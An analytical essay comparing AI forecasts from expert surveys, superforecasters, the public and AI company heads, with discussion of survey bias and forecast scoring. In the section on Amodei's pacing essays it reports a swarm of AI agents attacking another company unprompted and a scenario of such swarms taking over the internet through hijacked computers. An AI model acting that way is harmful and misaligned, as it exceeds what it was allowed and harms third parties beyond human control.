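LEAP offers the cleanest comparison, since all three groups answer the same questions at the same time. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts for it, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. They looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel isn't a random sample of any profession. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute got these answers:

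| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which there is a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Average level of AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
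| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

(The hours are a human expert's working time. Levels 7 and 8 on the Richter scale are technologies of the decade and of the century.)

The groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were nearly the same, but their dates for eight-hour tasks were up to nine years apart. Task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts expected it to more than double in about eight months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027, and even at the pace implied by the public's lower forecast for 2026, it would do so around the end of 2027. So the groups seem to disagree mainly about how sharply progress will slow after 2026, unless many people answered the two questions without comparing them.

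Questions about whether AI will be good for people divide the groups differently. People who choose a career in AI probably already think well of it, which could make experts look more hopeful than the public. But superforecasters didn't choose a career in AI, and an even larger share of them expected it to be good for the country. Career choice therefore can't fully explain why the public is less hopeful, although superforecasters are unusual in other ways too. On AI's effect on relationships, the experts and the public agree, but the superforecasters differ.

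In response to LEAP's 2025 questions, the public also expected slower change than the experts did. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. The experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips by then, and the public expected 12% (summarized on Wladawsky-Berger's blog, 2025).

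To check whether members of the public had rushed their answers, Murphy and colleagues compared people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who hadn't. Neither group systematically expected more progress. The forecasts of experts and the public also overlapped a lot. If you pick one person at random from each group, the expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress. Taken literally, that means the expert gives the faster forecast about 58 times in 100, rather than 50.

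The institute told everyone who answered the question on work hours that AI was already assisting with 2% of those hours, and anchoring on that figure may have brought the groups' answers closer together.

LEAP can also show whether opinion has changed, because many of the same people answer again. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the Richter scale answers of people who took part in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average barely moved. These changes can't be due to new recruits, though the people who stayed on the panel may differ from those who left.

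### Disagreement among the experts

The experts disagree widely with one another. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. On medicine, the most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

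AI researchers may not realize how divided they are. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to the 2023 ESPAI how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

An expert's profession explains little of this spread. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. This is some evidence against the common idea that economists are the skeptics and engineers the enthusiasts. But the groups were small enough to hide a moderate difference. If the 339 experts divided evenly into four groups of about 85, and half of the people in one group held some view, the share in another group would have to differ by about

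$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{85} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{85}} \approx 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

before the usual test would detect it. The industry group also combines staff of the leading AI companies with other people in industry, so a distinctive view among the former could disappear in the average.

### Where experts and superforecasters part ways

Experts and superforecasters agree much less about extreme outcomes. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting project that asked both groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters (95% interval 0.10–0.75%) and 3% among the AI experts (95% interval 0.49–10%).

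The same project questioned 15 specialists in general existential risk, who gave the highest median, 4.75%. People who think the risk of extinction is negligible are unlikely to make a career of studying it, so a survey would probably find a high median even if every specialist answered.

Forecasts of a sudden acceleration in AI progress show a similar gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. If that figure comes from the superforecasters, as the context suggests, then much of their doubt is about whether AI will get that good, rather than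 what would happen if it did.

The superforecasters could be giving lower numbers because they have a better sense of how rare extreme events are, or because they know less about AI. Either explanation fits the fact that they agree with the experts about work hours and taxis but not about extinction.

### Executives and their employees

The NBER study by Yotzov and colleagues also asked workers its employment question. Executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. The executives' figure covers four countries, but the employees were all American, so it's fairer to compare them with American executives, who expected a fall of 1.2%. That widens the gap from 1.2 percentage points to 1.7.

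Executives know their own hiring plans, while employees may not notice a vacancy that is never advertised. Employees might also be thinking of their own team, or being optimistic. But they may have a better idea of how much work the software leaves undone. A survey of executives and employees at the same firms would show how much of the gap comes from their positions and how much from differences between the firms sampled.

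### Company researchers and academics

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked whether AI could automate AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI system designs a better one, faster than the last time, until the process no longer needs people. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

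Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path from gradual improvements to automated AI research. The academics were more divided and more skeptical about explosive growth, and several thought automating AI research would take conceptual breakthroughs. Both groups had exceptions, including one professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student and one company researcher who expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

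The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they had watched progress up close and seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong. They also said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, while an academic who brings it up risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", as one PhD student put it. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI. The more skeptical interviewees added that AI companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

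Some company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. This selection could produce a large gap between the two groups without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a university field has 100 researchers, half of whom expect an intelligence explosion, and 30 of the believers and 5 of the doubters take jobs at AI companies. Believers now make up 86% of those who left and 31% of those who stayed. Someone who surveyed both groups could easily conclude that working at an AI company had convinced people.

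Twenty-five interviews can show which arguments people find persuasive, but not how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of their participants through recommendations and professional contacts. Others had published on self-improving AI or presented at workshops on related subjects, so they were probably more interested in it than most academics. The researchers also used Claude, an AI system, to sort the interviewees' positions into categories, which may have introduced errors.

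Even if the sample had been random, it is small enough that a gap between the groups could be due to chance. Suppose six of the seven company researchers and three of the nine academics had called the path clear. If their workplace made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in 18. Field and colleagues make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe.

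The divide between industry and academia is smaller in larger surveys. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median answer in both groups was a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and LEAP's industry professionals mostly agreed with its other experts. The leading AI companies may differ from the rest of industry, or the divide may be specific to explosive growth, but we can't tell which from the interviews.

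Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. If they are right, company researchers will have seen systems that academics haven't, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the two groups disagree because company researchers are better informed or because they are more inclined to believe in the technology.

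### Who answers the researchers' survey?

The ESPAI's organizers worked to reach people who had no special interest in the future of AI. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the six publication venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Some messages bounced, leaving 18,459 working addresses. Of the people at those addresses, 15% responded, compared with 17% in 2022. In 2024, AI Impacts invited tens of thousands of people and reports 1,580 respondents, so the response rate must have fallen again.

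The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents could claim $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. The team first offered the payment to one small group of researchers and not to another, then extended it to everyone after the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate. Everyone received several reminders.

The team then looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Some groups were clearly under-represented, but mostly their answers weren't very different:

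| Group | How often they took part | How their answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same 5% median for extinction as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the average rate | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
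| Researchers in Asia | 84% of the average rate | Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier and gave a median of 10% for extinction |

Asia is the most important case because researchers there were less likely to answer and those who had studied there had different opinions, but correcting for this would have little effect on the published dates. People with first degrees from Asia made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave their region. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share would be about 46%. Their forecast is 11 years earlier, so giving them 7 percentage points more weight would bring the HLMI date forward by less than a year.

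The survey also recruited from more venues in 2023 than in 2022, which might have changed who took part. Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at the two original conferences with everyone else. The two groups' forecasts differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for full automation of labor, both very small compared with the changes between the two surveys.

These checks provide little information about the leading AI companies. The comparison with non-respondents treats everyone in industry as one group, whether they train the most advanced models or detect fraud for a bank. The survey invited only people with a recent paper at one of the six venues, so it misses anyone whose employer keeps their work secret. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented for both reasons. If they hold the views that Field and colleagues heard in interviews,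 a fully representative survey would give somewhat earlier dates.

### The critics' case

In the Scientific American article on the 2023 survey, several AI researchers argued that the survey was biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from the point of view of people who fear extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered and later regretted it, objecting that the questions included no explanation of how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation. She suspected that busy people do the same and that junior researchers reply more often, and she complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

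Mitchell was right about who replies, since highly cited researchers took part less often. But this seems to make little difference to the results, because those who did take part were about as worried as everyone else. The exception is people with 20 or more years in their field, 48% of whom gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Her complaint about ethics conferences is about who counts as an AI researcher, which response rates can't settle.

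Dietterich refused because of his opinions, which makes him a clear example of non-response bias. In October 2025 AI Impacts replied to criticism of this kind by arguing that there can't have been many like him. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. People who opened the survey and left without answering could see only the first three pages of questions, and extinction came up only on the third.

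In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering, while 2,778 stayed. In the worst case, all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would be just under 5%. This case is implausible, since it assumes that nobody left because they were busy.

The people who never opened the survey are a bigger problem, because there are so many of them. If a fraction $r$ of those invited respond, and a share $p_R$ of the respondents and $p_N$ of the others hold some view, the survey overstates how common the view is by

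$$p_R - \bigl[r\,p_R + (1-r)\,p_N\bigr] = (1-r)(p_R - p_N)$$

With $r$ at 15%, almost the whole difference between respondents and non-respondents becomes error in the survey result. The true median would fall below 5% if 49% or fewer of the non-respondents would answer 5% or higher, compared with 58% of the respondents. That nine-point gap is plausible, but it would push the median only slightly below 5%. A true median close to zero would require a far larger gap.

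AI Impacts' best evidence against such a difference comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had little reason to take part out of concern, yet their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. It is therefore very unlikely that the 5% came from worried people signing up in large numbers. Researchers who find the subject silly may still have stayed away, although the invitation was so vague that they had little warning of what the survey covered.

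The published results are less clear about people who had thought a lot about the subject. In one table in the paper by Grace and colleagues, 71% of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but in another their median was 5%. Both figures can't be right if they describe the same people. The check on people who had thought little about the subject doesn't depend on these figures.

Strong self-selection can produce much more extreme results, as it probably did when Kestin and Soares polled the audience at the Harvard talk. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may instead over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential, since people seldom enter a field they expect to fail. That could make forecasts too early, whether or not respondents also worry about AI.

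The article also objects that AI Impacts has received funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. AI Impacts replies that this kind of work is easy to fund, so it has little reason to please any particular funder, and that it tried to reduce bias by spending much of the money on paying respondents. The questions and anonymized answers are public, so readers can check the survey themselves. Open Philanthropy helped fund both the 2023 survey and LEAP, so its funding can't easily explain why their results differ.

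### Does a 4% response rate make a survey worse?

AI Impacts compares its survey with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger. That would mean about 4,250 respondents, but only 4% of the people invited took part. According to AI Impacts, the team didn't report any efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts has an obvious interest in the comparison because it ran one of the two surveys.

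Going from a 15% response rate to 4% raises $(1-r)$ in the formula above from 0.85 to 0.96, so the same difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents would cause only 13% more bias. Whether that difference is larger in one survey than in the other matters more, and response rates don't measure this. A team that hides the topic, pays people and compares respondents with non-respondents can get better results with a 15% response rate than a team that skips these steps would get with 40%.

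AI Impacts suggests offering some researchers much more than $50 to answer, and checking whether the results change. If those who answer only for several hundred dollars give the same forecasts as those who answer for $50, the people who refuse both offers probably wouldn't give very different forecasts either.

### Which differences are real?

The gap between experts and the public is probably real. It appears on many identically worded questions, and inattentive respondents don't seem to explain it. The experts' greater fear of extreme outcomes also persists when everyone answers the same question, but people who worry about AI are more likely to specialize in it, so the size of that gap partly depends on which specialists the organizers invite. Executives and employees also differ when they answer the same question, though recruitment may have exaggerated the gap.

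Existing surveys can't separate the difference between company researchers and academics from the effects of recruitment. Even if everyone responded, a survey wouldn't show whether working at a company changes people's forecasts, because beliefs also affect where people choose to work. Questioning the same people before and after they move from a university to an AI company could help. If they already expected an intelligence explosion as academics, the companies are attracting people who believe in one, but if their forecasts change only after they arrive, something they see or hear there is changing their minds.

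## What do the heads of AI companies predict, and why might they differ from surveyed experts?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft's AI division have all predicted that AI will match or beat people at most intellectual work by about 2027. In their latest survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. These company heads seem more optimistic than the researchers, but the gap also partly reflects how public predictions are worded and which ones get repeated.

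This is how their main predictions stood in December 2026:

| Speaker and date | Event | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | "Most likely" 2026–2027 | Open |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Three to six months | True at Anthropic, he says; unclear elsewhere |
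| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | "Might" come by the end of 2026 | Due within weeks |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI replaces the work of software engineers | Within a year | Due within weeks |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI fully automates most professional computer work | February to August 2027 | Open |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |

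### Musk's deadlines

*Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that Musk's 2024 prediction was bolder than his earlier ones. The best evidence that it failed comes from Dario Amodei, a rival with every reason to boast. In February 2026, two months after the deadline, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for the podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* and raised the idea that the technology was nearly there and only adoption was slow. Amodei replied, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," and said that if it existed, everyone in Washington would know.

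Musk had already moved the date by then. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), he said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year and could surpass humanity's collective intelligence within five years. He had given the same five-year estimate in April 2024, so that deadline had moved back by 21 months.

At the end of August Musk posted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, objects in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk had simply pushed the old date back by two years. That's a little unfair, because the new claim leaves out physical work and sets a stricter standard for everything else. Three weeks later Musk changed the wording again, saying that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest (Jin,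 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*). Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars against both the 2024 and the August 2026 predictions and got no reply. A million dollars is so little to Musk that we can infer almost nothing about his confidence from his silence.

El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk announced on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. If he was right, his January prediction came true five weeks early. His post named no model and gave no evidence, but it replied to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said he had found a proof with Claude, the company's AI model.

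That claim has held up fairly well so far. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT successfully checked the proof with software on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. The software can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Alpöge has not published a version that a person could read, and he says the machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long. If the proof is correct, Claude supplied the crucial steps in solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for over 150 years. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving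 a problem of this kind by about 2050.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, answered Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old. These are good objections if "smarter than any human" covers everything a person can learn to do, but they don't apply to Musk's August prediction, which was only about digital work. In January, Musk didn't say whether he meant all human abilities or only digital work, and he said only that it "might" happen, so both he and his critics will be able to claim they were right when the deadline arrives at the end of December.

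### How confident is Amodei?

Amodei's best-known date comes from his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", as quoted by 404 Media. He was less sure at Davos that month. According to Windows Central, he said he didn't know if it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer".

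The closest thing to a survey answer is in Amodei's interview with Patel. Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years there will be what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a vast number of AI systems that each match or exceed a Nobel laureate. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

These numbers fit the exponential curve that served as an example for averaging forecasts. With a median of three years, the chance within ten years is

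$$F(10) = 1 - 2^{-10/3} \approx 90\%$$

The same curve gives about a 35% chance that the geniuses arrive by the end of 2027. With a median of two years, the chance is about 48%. So in February 2026 Amodei, who is known for predicting 2026 or 2027, probably thought a later date slightly more likely than not. This reconstruction is rough, because it assumes the shape of the curve and because Amodei was speaking off the cuff (later in the interview he put the ten-year chance at "99%, 95%").

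He is still far more optimistic than the surveyed experts. He gave an even chance by early 2029 at the latest, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The difference can't be explained by his predicting an easier event, because his standard of a Nobel laureate is higher than LEAP's, and LEAP's other conditions would have to add a very long delay to account for twenty years.

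His predictions about jobs are less clear. In an essay of January 2026 he expected AI to "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The same month, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying at Davos that AI would eliminate half of all white-collar jobs within five years and replace the work of software engineers within one. The Davos version is stronger, because a job can be disrupted without being eliminated and most white-collar jobs aren't entry-level, so whether the prediction proves right could depend on which version is used. Amodei may have made a bolder claim at Davos than in his essay, or the reporter may have shortened what he said.

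### Nine-tenths of the code

The deadline for one of Amodei's forecasts has clearly passed. In 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. Nobody can check the forecast for the whole industry, because there is no public count of the lines that programmers write worldwide. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". That could mean 51% or 95%, and it covers only the companies where the share is likely to be highest.

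Amodei himself calls writing 90% of the lines of code "a very weak criterion", and complains that people heard it as a claim that 90% of software engineers would be unnecessary. Before that happened, AI might write all the code, then take over 90% of the rest of the job (setting up systems, testing features, writing memos), then all of it, and engineers could still find new work managing the machines. AI can also write 90% of a company's code and speed up its work only modestly. When Patel asked about productivity, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15–20% overall, compared with about 5% six months before.

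Something similar happened to an older prediction. In 2023 Amodei told Patel to expect, within three years, systems that would be hard to distinguish from a well-educated person in an hour-long conversation. Patel thinks Amodei was right, but says he himself had assumed that such a system could also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it couldn't. Company heads may be good at predicting what their models will do and much worse at predicting the consequences, or their audience may be assuming consequences that the company heads never predicted.

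### Eighteen months for office work

Suleyman's prediction to the Financial Times mixes AI's ability with its adoption. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He added that most of the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months".

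If "fully automated" means that firms will have stopped using people for these tasks, Suleyman will almost certainly be wrong. Eight months after his prediction, few of the chief executives in KPMG's survey saw transformational results from AI agents. If he meant that a machine could do the tasks, whether he is right depends on which tasks are counted and how much human checking "fully" allows. Fortune (2026) took the prediction to be about employment and wrote that law and business graduates would be out of luck in 18 months. Suleyman's quoted words are about tasks, and the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts shows how much the difference between automating tasks and replacing workers can matter.

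### Why a quotation differs from a survey answer

Company heads choose which event to predict, while survey respondents answer a question someone else wrote. An executive can choose an event that sounds like the end of office work but commits them to very little. Respondents have to give a probability or several dates, whereas Musk can say "might" without giving either. Survey organizers also count every answer, including the unremarkable ones, but a chief executive who expects AGI in 2045 is unlikely to make headlines.

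This last difference can produce very early dates even if everyone is honest. Suppose that ten company heads privately expect AGI at dates scattered evenly at random over the next $T = 20$ years. Their average is ten years away. If newspapers report only the earliest of the $n = 10$ dates, readers will on average see

$$\frac{T}{n+1} = \frac{20}{11} \approx 1.8 \text{ years}$$

The same thing can happen when one person gives many interviews, as Amodei does, and people repeat the boldest sentence from each without its qualifications. A fair comparison with a survey would need an answer from every company head, including those who prefer not to make predictions.

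Public statements have the advantage of coming with a name, while answers to the researcher surveys are published anonymously. Anyone can hold the April 2024 prediction against Musk, though this seems to do little to restrain him.

The audience matters too. Amodei's essay about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, argued for keeping advanced chips out of China, which sounds much more urgent if the decisive AI systems are two years away rather than twenty. Quartz read his January 2026 essay as partly a "positioning statement". Musk made his Davos prediction in conversation with Larry Fink, who runs the world's largest investment firm. Suleyman's company sells Copilot, an AI tool for the office workers whose tasks he expects to disappear. Each of them would have had less to gain from predicting 2045, though this doesn't show that they don't believe what they say.

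### What do they know that outsiders don't?

Company heads see new models before outsiders do. If Anthropic has a model in January that the public gets in July, Amodei knows what it can do six months before the public does. This could easily justify a bolder forecast for the coming year. It can't explain much of the gap between a forecast of 2029 and one of 2050, because nobody has seen the models of 2029. For those years everyone has to extrapolate, and the trend that Amodei relies on is largely public. He wrote in January 2026 that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential continued, "which is not certain, but now has a decade-long track record". An outsider can look at the same track record and expect progress to slow.

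Insiders can also misjudge what they see. Patel brought up a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it sees the results in a new model every few months. Patel replied that the leading companies keep overtaking each other, which would be surprising if having the best coding model helped a company so much. Amodei thinks the advantage has only recently become large enough to matter.

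Companies' spending might be better evidence of what their heads believe. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if a country of geniuses was one to three years away. Amodei replied that the company began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualized revenue, after growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But Anthropic has to order data centers a year or two ahead. If it bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

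Amodei's caution is consistent with his forecast, since someone who thinks the odds are even shouldn't risk the company on them. As Patel pointed out, it is also consistent with privately expecting a much longer wait. Amodei denied this and also predicted that AI will be bringing in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. That prediction is easier to check than anything in the table, because companies publish their accounts and checking them doesn't require a definition of intelligence.

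### Asking to slow down

Amodei has asked for slower progress, which would be strange if these predictions were only advertising. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate to limit the pace, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China.

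A cynic would say Amodei's warnings serve Anthropic's commercial interests. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful is also a claim that it is powerful. The only step Anthropic took alone was to admit the evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow anything down. The steps that would slow progress would also bind its competitors, and a company near the front loses little if everybody slows down together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of the essay, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word.

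Some facts don't fit the cynical reading. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, and they are unlikely to have done so to help Anthropic sell its shares. (Altman and Hassabis also run leading companies, so they too might gain from a slowdown that preserved each company's position.) Amodei was also inviting regulation that could seriously hurt his company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, and said that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also complains that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while asking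 for restraint.

On balance, the essays are decent evidence that Amodei believes his own forecasts, since he would have little reason to ask Congress in 2026 to limit the speed of AI development if he privately expected AGI in 2045. But his sincerity doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are probably also more likely to found AI companies, so the heads of these companies would sincerely predict short timelines whether or not those predictions were any good.

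A slowdown would also make the forecasts harder to judge. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he told Patel that his forecast might be off by about that much anyway. If governments adopt his speed limits and the country of geniuses arrives in 2029, he could credit the limits for the delay, while Marcus could say the forecast had been wrong from the start.

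## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and programming. They have also mostly expected it to produce benefits at work sooner than it did. This is based on a few dozen forecasts, nearly all about a single test score or a single year. The dates by which respondents to recent surveys see a 50% chance of human-level machines are still years away, so nobody can score those forecasts yet.

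### Scoring a probability

If somebody gives an event a 30% chance, neither outcome proves them wrong. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts and a rule for adding up the errors. The usual rule is the Brier score. For each of $n$ forecasts, take the probability $p_i$ and subtract the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then square the differences and average them:

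$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. Answering 50% to everything gets 0.25, so a score close to that is poor.

Take the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance in 2022 and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Their scores on this question are

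$$(0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.84 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95$$

If no system had reached gold, the scores would have been 0.007 and 0.0005. The superforecasters' lower number therefore made their score about 0.12 worse, and would have made it only about 0.007 better if no system had reached gold. It was the better forecast only if the true chance was below about 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. A single question can't show whether the true chance was that low, since events with a 3% chance sometimes happen.

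### The 2022 tournament

These forecasts come from the tournament that also produced the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction. It put 172 questions to 169 people, and by 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the answers. On four questions about AI, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
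|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the chances of AI doing at least as well as it did, a well-calibrated group should average about 50% over many questions, because progress should beat its middle guess half the time and fall short of it half the time. If the four questions were unrelated, the chance of a calibrated group averaging as low as the superforecasters did would be

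$$\frac{(4 \times 0.097)^4}{4!} \approx 0.001$$

The same formula gives about 4% for the experts' average. But the four questions are related, since better language models probably helped with all of them, so the superforecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

The experts were more accurate on these questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

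Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked terribly for AI benchmarks, so this result reflects the mix of questions more than anything about AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. This partly supports the survey organizers' practice of combining many answers, although doing so can't remove an error that most respondents share.

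The people with the best short-range records disagree about extinction, so we can't use their records to decide which estimate to trust. The institute sorted participants into quarters by short-range accuracy and found no significant relationship between accuracy and their estimates of any long-range risk.

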